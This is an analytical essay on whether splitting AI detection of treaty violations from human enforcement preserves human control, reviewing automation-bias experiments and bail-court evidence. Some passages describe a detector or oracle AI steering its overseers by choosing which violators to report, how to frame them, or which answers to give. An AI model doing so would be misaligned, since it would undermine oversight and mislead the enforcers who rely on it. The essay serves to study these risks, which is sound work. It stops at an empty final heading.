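# Automation Bias and Framing in Human Enforcement of AI Violation Reports

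## Splitting detection from enforcement, and the objection to it

Security agreements between states, such as treaties limiting nuclear warheads, need a way to detect violations and a way to respond to them. Several recent proposals would give the first job to an AI system and leave the second to people. The AI system, or *detector*, monitors data centres, factories or laboratories and issues a *violation report*, which names a party that has probably broken a rule and includes any evidence the detector attaches. The *enforcer*, a human official, committee or government with the formal power to act, then decides whether to believe the report and how to respond, for example by asking for an explanation, sending inspectors or imposing sanctions.

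Splitting detection from enforcement is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI with force. The objection is that human enforcement may turn out to be a formality. People sometimes give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify, which psychologists call automation bias. Even an enforcer without that bias sees only the cases the detector reports, with the wording, emphasis and stated confidence the detector gives them (its *framing*). Either way, the AI could have de facto control, settling outcomes in practice without any formal power to decide them. Almost no study has tested treaty enforcers with AI reports, so most of the evidence comes from other settings where people act on machine output.

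### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of this split in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom asks what would happen if some future technology made mass destruction cheap and easy enough for a lone individual, and argues that stabilising such a world would take far greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feeds in real time and relays anything it classifies as suspicious to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches, listens and chooses a response. The officer might speak to the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", because the thought experiment is about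 what people might have to give up for prevention. Unlike in most later designs, the officer sees the raw feed.

An older source is the "oracle", which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, define as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They wanted a way to use a system far more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to give it safe goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous, because people act on its answers, and a system that predicts its readers well could pick answers that steer them. A detector is close to an oracle with one standing question, whether anyone has broken the rule. It has one disadvantage compared with an oracle, which is that its users mostly wait for it to report instead of choosing what to ask.

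Work on agreements about AI also separates detection from enforcement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat verification as giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations", and leave enforcement out of scope. One of their suggestions is an "evaluations bot", an AI that two rival states would build jointly and both trust. It would run tests on a country's secret models and output only a non-sensitive result.

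The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further. It is a detailed scenario for a deal between the United States and China, offered as a recommendation. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the most capable AIs do and escalate anything suspicious to human monitors. Governments give AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles only around 2040, after years of this monitoring, once people are very certain that AIs have the goals they are supposed to have.

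### Why a machine that only reports seems to need less trust

A machine that controls force can do harm in one step, before anyone has examined its reasons, whereas one that only reports needs a human to carry out each harm. This gives people time to notice that a report makes no sense. It also limits the damage from a false report to what the enforcers are willing to do in response, though that may still be severe. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty for that purpose, Aaron Scher discusses responses that range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

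*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers AI chips that block forbidden work. In one design, each chip throttles itself unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation that it is complying. If the foreign inspecting party issues those confirmations, it can also switch off a rival's data centres, with or without good reason. Baker and colleagues therefore point to safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also sketch a variant in which the inspected country's own chips issue the confirmations while the inspecting party monitors the traffic, which gives that party "visibility but not veto power". Their concern is abuse by states rather than misbehaviour by a machine, but the remedy is also to separate monitoring from the power to enforce.

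Human judgement after detection is also useful for working out what caused a technical mismatch. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (Cankaya, 2026), which describes a design for monitoring data centres between rival states, points out that a mismatch could be cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or the screening software misjudging an odd case. False alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the inspecting side treats every bug as a deliberate breach, but the agreement deters less if cheats can pass off real breaches as malfunctions. Somebody has to tell the two apart, and the design requires the parties to agree on a procedure for doing so.

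### A running example

Suppose a group of states agrees to limit how much computing anyone may use on a single training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The agreement covers 1,000 monitored data centres, of which ten are secretly breaking the limit and 990 are complying. An AI detector reads the monitoring data from every site and sends violation reports to a council of member states, which alone can order an inspection or a penalty. The detector may miss a violator, report an innocent site, or describe a real breach in terms that make it seem more or less serious than it is.

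The numbers are invented, but the agreement resembles real proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. A 2026 proposal, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, would track key points in AI infrastructure to find hidden training runs and unregistered data centres. As an example of a possible limit, it cites the threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

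### The objection, step by step

In its full form the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Enforcers learn of violations mainly from the detector.
2. They act on its reports by default.
3. Even when they deliberate, the detector has already chosen which cases they see and in what terms.
4. Whoever settles these things largely settles the outcome.
5. So the split saves little trust. The detector must be almost as trustworthy as a machine that enforces the rules itself.

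Premise 1 looks strong for AI agreements, in large part because of secrecy. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* traces Cankaya's design step by step. In that design, devices at the edge of a data centre record a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic. Later the inspecting party picks some fingerprints at random, and the data centre's owner must supply the matching data inside a sealed environment on the premises. There, computers belonging to each side rerun the computation, screen it for forbidden uses and compare verdicts. Nothing leaves the sealed environment unless the verdicts agree, and by default very little leaves even then, perhaps only the fingerprints. This secrecy makes the scheme tolerable to rivals who fear espionage, but it also means that an enforcer outside receives a verdict and very little to check it against.

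The volume of checks is also a reason to automate detection, though a weaker one than one might expect. If a share *p* of a site's traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all come up clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, notes that 300 clean checks a day are therefore enough to be 95% sure that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. A staffed office could perhaps read 300 files a day for one data centre, but it would have to read 300,000 a day for the 1,000 sites in the running example.

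Still, whether premise 1 holds depends partly on what treaty designers choose. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways of verifying compliance, and three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. An enforcer with those sources can compare them with the detector's reports. It is hard to say how much this would help, since Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

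Premise 2 is a claim about human behaviour, so experiments on how far people defer to machines are directly relevant. The proposals do little to rule it out, because they tend not to specify what happens once a report arrives. *A system overview* calls the meaning of "investigation" a partly political question and leaves it out of scope. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a failed audit might go to a neutral third party's computer or to a visiting team of humans, depending on the treaty. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan goes into great detail on making computing visible to governments but contains no actual decision procedures. If nobody has written down what humans should do with a report, the obvious default is to do what it suggests.

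Premise 3 holds more firmly for some designs than for others. In Cankaya's design, the screening software influences what counts as suspicious but not which samples it examines, because the inspecting party draws them at random. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether its outputs amount to a forbidden use takes judgement, and the design would leave much of that judgement to AI "inspector agents". The detector in the running example has more influence still, because it monitors all 1,000 sites and the council learns about a site only if the detector reports it.

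### Two separate routes to the same conclusion

Premises 2 and 3 are independent, although both leave the machine in charge. Suppose a council investigates every report and rejects every wrong one, so premise 2 is false. The detector reports five of the ten violators and omits the other five, which all belong to one country. The council correctly confirms the five reports, but half the violators go free because of premise 3 alone.

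Now suppose the treaty requires the detector to file the same form for each of the 1,000 sites, in a fixed order, with the same measurements and a yes-or-no verdict. The detector can't leave anything out or choose its wording, so premise 3 is false. But the council approves every "yes" without reading the measurements, so premise 2 alone is enough for a compliant site to be penalized if the detector wrongly marks it as a violator.

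The argument therefore needs premises 1 and 4, but only one of premises 2 and 3. Evidence that people readily overrule machines would counter premise 2 but not premise 3, while a rule requiring complete, standardised reports would counter premise 3 but not premise 2. The two premises also give the detector different powers. Its choice of which cases to report can shield the guilty even when enforcers check everything thoroughly, but the detector cannot easily get the innocent punished unless enforcers defer to it.

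Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion probably claims too much. People might have to trust a machine not to use force on its own initiative, and they might have to trust its judgements. Splitting detection from enforcement removes the need for most of the first kind of trust, whatever humans do with the reports. The objection concerns the second kind. A minister who relies on an intelligence service is in much the same position as the council, yet few people conclude that the service might as well command the army. The objection is strongest where a report alone is enough to trigger something severe and hard to reverse.

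### Rubber stamps and reasoned agreement

Critics often express premise 2 by saying that the humans would only rubber-stamp the machine's reports. An enforcer *rubber-stamps* a report if they would have approved it whatever its merits, so frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose two enforcers each approve 98% of correct reports. The first also approves 98% of incorrect reports, and is therefore rubber-stamping. The second approves only 10% of incorrect reports, so their approval depends on whether the report is correct.

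When the detector is good, outsiders can find it almost impossible to tell a council that reviews reports carefully from one that never opens the file. If the detector in the running example sends ten reports and all ten are true, both councils will approve all ten. The time spent on a case is not a reliable sign either, because a council can hold long hearings that would have ended the same way whatever the evidence, and an expert can sometimes spot a bad report in a minute. The councils' decisions differ only when a report is wrong, which seldom happens with an accurate detector. Someone who wants to know which kind of council they have must either wait for a false report and be able to recognise it, or plant one.

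## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments show

Psychologists have tested how people respond to deliberately wrong automated advice since at least 1992, when Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this as the seminal aviation study.

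Later work usually starts from the experiment in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?* Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only their instruments and did better. A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. People missed problems because they had the aid, not because they were careless in general. When the aid worked properly, it helped modestly. It is useful most of the time, which is one reason people keep it despite the errors.

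### Defining the bias

Automation bias, or giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, someone acts on the machine's wrong advice, as the pilots did when they shut down a working engine. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A pilot might overlook a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter showed the drift.

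In the running example, the council commits a commission error if it penalises a compliant data centre on a false report even though the site's records, already in the file, show that nothing happened. It commits an omission error if it ignores a whistleblower's letter about a site because the detector has never reported that site. Omission errors matter for premise 3 as well as premise 2, because a detector can hide a violator by leaving it out only if the council has stopped checking other sources.

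According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a person who follows a wrong machine shows automation bias only if they had access to evidence against its output that somebody with the right expertise could have recognised with enough effort. If the workload or the design of the system put that evidence out of reach, the error is not automation bias. In treaty verification, a council that receives only a verdict from a sealed audit, with nothing to compare it to, could therefore approve every false report without showing automation bias. It would still be a rubber stamp, and premise 2 would still be true of it. Experiments on automation bias test only one of the ways in which premise 2 could hold.

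Automation bias is easy to confuse with three related ideas. *Complacency* is a failure to monitor well. People who supervise an automated system detect its malfunctions less often than people who do the job by hand. Complacency overlaps heavily with the kind of automation bias in which people don't check. *Anchoring* is the tendency to be swayed by the first figure or claim, whoever supplies it. *Liking for algorithms* is an attitude, and people can admire AI and still check its work.

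Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain a common measure of how far advice moves people, the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose a council member thinks there is a 40% chance that a site broke the limit, reads a report that puts it at 90%, and settles on 65%. The weight is (65 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. On average, people move only about 30% of the way. To tell automation bias from ordinary anchoring, an experimenter has to give people the same advice under a human label and a machine label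 and compare the weights.

### When deference is a fault

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that was easy to get. In the strong form, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence, since the person ought to have checked. In the strong form, they argue, people who treat a verdict as more credible than their own simply because it came from a machine have given up some of their autonomy and failed in a duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high. They accept that deferring may be rational when a machine reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify, and that human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases.

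Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the machine can actually do, however unsure of themselves the user feels. They are responding to the possible objection that strong bias hardly exists, because someone who sees contrary evidence and still follows the machine may just have little confidence in their own judgement, which makes deferring look sensible. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI scores the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data underrepresented people with this sort of income, but defers anyway because the AI is usually right.

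The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to doubt this score. Without such a reason, a bad outcome would prove little, because anyone who defers to a machine that is right 95% of the time will be wrong 5% of the time and may still have acted reasonably. By the same standard, a council member is at fault for accepting a report about a new type of chip without question if they know that nobody ever tested the detector on that type. A member who doesn't know this may not be at fault.

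### Why people defer

The oldest explanation for automation bias is that people accept a machine's verdict to save themselves the effort of checking. Researchers also used to blame divided attention, because the first studies involved pilots doing several things at once. But divided attention can't fully explain the bias, since a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the same errors in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in a scan.

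Another explanation is that people credit machines with authority. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Telling participants why the aid might err made them trust it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants saw a stranger's record in a game and decided whether to cooperate with them. Among participants who judged the stranger very likely to back out, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labeled as an AI's encouraged them to. Advice labeled as a human expert's had no significant effect.

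Effort and authority seem to matter in different situations. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice when the contrary information was in plain view. When people had to look for that information, the belief predicted much less, and vigilance and effort mattered more. A council that already has the raw measurements would be in the first situation, and one that must order an inspection to learn anything would be in the second.

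Diluted responsibility is the least settled of the proposed causes. If people check less because somebody else is also responsible, pairs should do worse than individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this and found that two-person crews and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error. Adding a second person didn't reduce errors either, so a committee may be no safer than a single official. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through flights in which automation sometimes failed, and found that making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that were never there, so an enforcer's sincere account of having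 checked the evidence is weak proof that they did.

Institutions can lead people to defer to a machine they don't trust. In one survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A diplomat would have the same worry about voting to dismiss a report that might later prove true, but laboratory experiments almost entirely miss this motive.

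### Security judgements by the public and by cadets

The experiments closest to treaty enforcement concern military identification. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from partly hidden images. After most answers, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, offered an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

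Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. With an AI adviser, harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, while the description "extensively tested" raised it by less than two. When advisers were described as well tested, people switched more often for the human than for the AI.

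These switching figures don't measure automation bias alone, because some of the advice was right and participants who switched to a correct answer were using it properly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is easily swayed than of who is irrational.

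A later study improves on both points. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes.

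Cadets also, reasonably, switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and they hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. It is uncertain whether military training explains why cadets differed from the public, because Kahn and colleagues surveyed the cadets in 2025 but the public in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. The cadets were also much better at the practice rounds, with 77% right against 52%, though the gap in following wrong advice remains after adjusting for practice scores. The experiment could detect only commission errors, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

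The same experiment's figures show far more distrust than deference, but they probably exaggerate the distrust. In about 45% of rounds, in both groups, participants did not switch to the AI's correct answer. Kahn and colleagues classify this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis counts 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the AI's. If so, people also abandoned correct answers for wrong ones at a higher rate than 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, because some of the wrong advice repeated what they already believed.

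### Checking an AI's work against a document

Enforcers would more often check a claim against a file than identify an aircraft in ten seconds. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar task with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that, "according to the AI", came from the table. They had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, using rules shown on the screen. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

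Workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling or digit mistake and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that were in the table but did not count under the rules. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because seeing that it was right required technical knowledge about how companies report electricity emissions.

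Errors in violation reports would often be of the harder type, because deciding whether a computation counts as a forbidden training run requires applying a definition, while checking a number in a log is clerical. Suppose the detector in the running example wrongly reports 20 of the 990 compliant sites. A council that catches 82% of false reports would wrongly act against about four sites, and one that catches 31% would wrongly act against about 14.

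Beck and colleagues did not include a group that saw the same figures attributed to a human, or a group that saw no figures, so the 31% might reflect how hard the rules were more than any special deference to AI. This makes little difference to premise 2, since the false report goes through either way. But it changes the remedy, because telling people to trust machines less would not help those who can't apply the rule.

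The experiment gives direct evidence for the role of effort. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the other workers, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse and may have been slightly better (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that people did not form a lasting judgement of the AI from a few early cases.

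### Experts and identical wrong verdicts

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of attributing a mark to an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Half the teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

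When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The harsh case is the relevant one for enforcement because a violation report is an accusation. Most of the remaining error, however, was also present with the human label, as teachers left much of a colleague's obvious mistake uncorrected.

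Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The data only partly support this. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, although the difference was smaller when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

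Pathologists also sometimes follow AI advice and sometimes rely on their own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the estimates made with its help, experts changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one when shown a wrong prediction. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing.

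That 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must have been higher. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often experts reverse their judgement without AI advice. Jovchevski and colleagues use this experiment as their main example of strong automation bias, in which people override a judgement they have already formed. The two-week gap makes that doubtful, because it was meant to let the experts forget their first judgement.

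Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately, with a model that treats each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's own first estimate and the AI's prediction. The expert's estimate had only slightly more weight than the AI's. This moderate pull towards the AI would be close to rational if the AI were about as good as the expert. It is a problem because the experts also moved towards predictions that were badly wrong.

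Feedback does not reliably correct automation bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labeled as more or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians in the final sample, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient recovered, yet they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the drug had no effect on any patient.

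The label misled the physicians partly by changing what evidence they collected. They gave the drug less often to patients with the "less sensitive" label, so they saw fewer of those patients recover, which seemed to confirm the label. A council could make the same mistake. If it inspects only the sites that the detector reports, it will find violations only there, and each year's record will make the detector look more reliable about the sites it didn't report.

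### Evidence of too little trust

Some experts underuse automated advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Two opinions based on the same image tend to be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Council members could make the same error if a national intelligence service and the detector rely on the same sensors and appear to confirm each other.

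Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people can also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms them. This fits poorly with a general tendency to defer to machines. The study of Greek teachers comes closest to showing that an AI label can raise scrutiny. When the marks were lenient, the teachers' low opinion of the AI went along with stricter correction, but the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On present evidence, the direction of the error depends on the task, the people and what the machine recommends.

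### What makes deference more or less likely

Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. The pathologists with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The AI label most clearly affected the Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between subgroups. Knowing the subject or knowing about AI seems to help, but simply feeling comfortable with AI does not.

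Workload and time pressure have less consistent effects than one might expect. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system, and wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% even in the simpler scenarios. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure made pathologists rely more on the AI and made their errors larger when they followed wrong advice, but it did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. Spending more time does not guarantee a better check either. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other characteristics, slower workers caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

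Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in that experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly rejected more correct figures. More than half of the figures counted in the results were wrong, so suspicion helped, and the same people might do worse with an AI that rarely makes mistakes. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

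A machine's record of accuracy may affect automation bias more than any trait of the user. Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a treaty's detector therefore reduces the number of false reports but probably makes the council less likely to catch those that remain.

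### How far the experiments support premise 2

Premise 2 holds that enforcers act on the detector's reports by default. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that people let through a substantial share of wrong machine reports, and that the share becomes large when checking means interpreting a rule instead of comparing two numbers. People don't approve every report. In recent experiments, cadets followed wrong advice in roughly one case in twelve, and online workers with little reason to care caught most clerical errors. The wrong reports that people let through are still enough to damage a treaty in which a single wrong finding could lead to sanctions or worse.

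In the experimental tasks, as in reading a violation report, a person receives a machine's claim with some evidence and can accept or reject it, and accepting is usually less work. The experiments differ from real reports in how often the machine is wrong. The aircraft adviser was wrong at random, and four of the seven emissions figures that counted were errors, so participants had plenty of reason to stay alert. Because a council might go years without seeing a false report, the experiments probably understate the danger in this respect.

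Other differences should make enforcers less deferential than the participants in these experiments. Nobody in the experiments risked a war or a rupture between allies, and earlier research suggests that people are more cautious about trusting algorithms when the stakes are higher. A council could also take weeks over a case, and its members would have political reasons to doubt a report about a friendly state. They would doubt true reports for the same reasons, so this doubt would reduce deference without necessarily improving judgement.

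The accused state's right to answer may matter most. None of these experiments let anyone who stood to lose from the machine's verdict contest it. An accused government would itself bring contrary evidence to the council, so the council would not have to look for it, which would remove much of the weak form of automation bias. The strong form could survive, because a guilty state would also deny the charge, and the council might come to treat every denial as uninformative. The reply will help more if the accused can show evidence that the council is able to check, but the secrecy that makes verification tolerable to rivals limits what the accused can show.

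## When deferring is right, and when people ignore alarms

In the laboratory experiments, following a machine that is wrong counts as a mistake, but someone who always followed an accurate machine would make few mistakes overall. This is the best reply to premise 2. If the detector recognises violations better than the council does, the council should usually accept its reports, and will do harm if it insists on its own judgement.

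Suppose the detector reaches the right verdict on 95% of sites and the council, working from the same file, on 80%, and suppose their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the council is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the detector is wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The detector is therefore right in about 83% of disagreements (19 out of 23), and a council that always overrode it would lower the accuracy of the final decisions from 95% to 80%. Overriding helps only if the council can tell which disagreements are the detector's errors, and that usually requires information the detector lacks.

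### Judges who override risk scores

Some of the best field evidence comes from American bail courts, many of which give judges a statistical risk score that they may ignore. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A scoring system rated each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, but 54% of recommendations to detain.

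It is hard to measure whether the overrides were wise, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. By comparing strict and lenient judges, they extrapolated what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released. They then estimated the misconduct rate each judge would have had by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Holding the release rate fixed separates judges who predict badly from those who are just more lenient than the system's designers.

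By this measure, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm alone would have, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference therefore seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A treaty council could easily react to a recent scandal in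 the same way.

The reply holds only if the machine is more accurate, which isn't always true. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk assessment that recommended either cash bail or release without it. The judge's unaided decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably improve accuracy. Always following the recommendations would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

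*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same scoring instrument in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges were harsher than the recommendations. When the instrument recommended release without cash bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases, and those who had seen it did so in about 72%. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. In both trials, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points. This is strong evidence against officials following a machine's recommendations by default, at least when they have long experience of making the same decision without them.

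### Overrides that are not about accuracy

People sometimes reject a recommendation because their goals differ from those the machine was built to serve. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for nonviolent felonies, and recommends diverting those with low scores from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

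Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young offenders, who receive high risk scores but whom courts have long treated as less culpable. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were wrong to resist depends on how one weighs those two effects. A council might likewise accept that a site broke the limit and still decline to penalise it, perhaps to keep a member state in the treaty. Counting that decision as an override would mistake a political choice for a disagreement about the facts.

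Deference also varies with who will get the blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. Council members would probably defer most when dismissing a report might look negligent. This is likely to happen during a crisis, when acting on a false report could do the most damage.

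### Inspectors and child-welfare screeners

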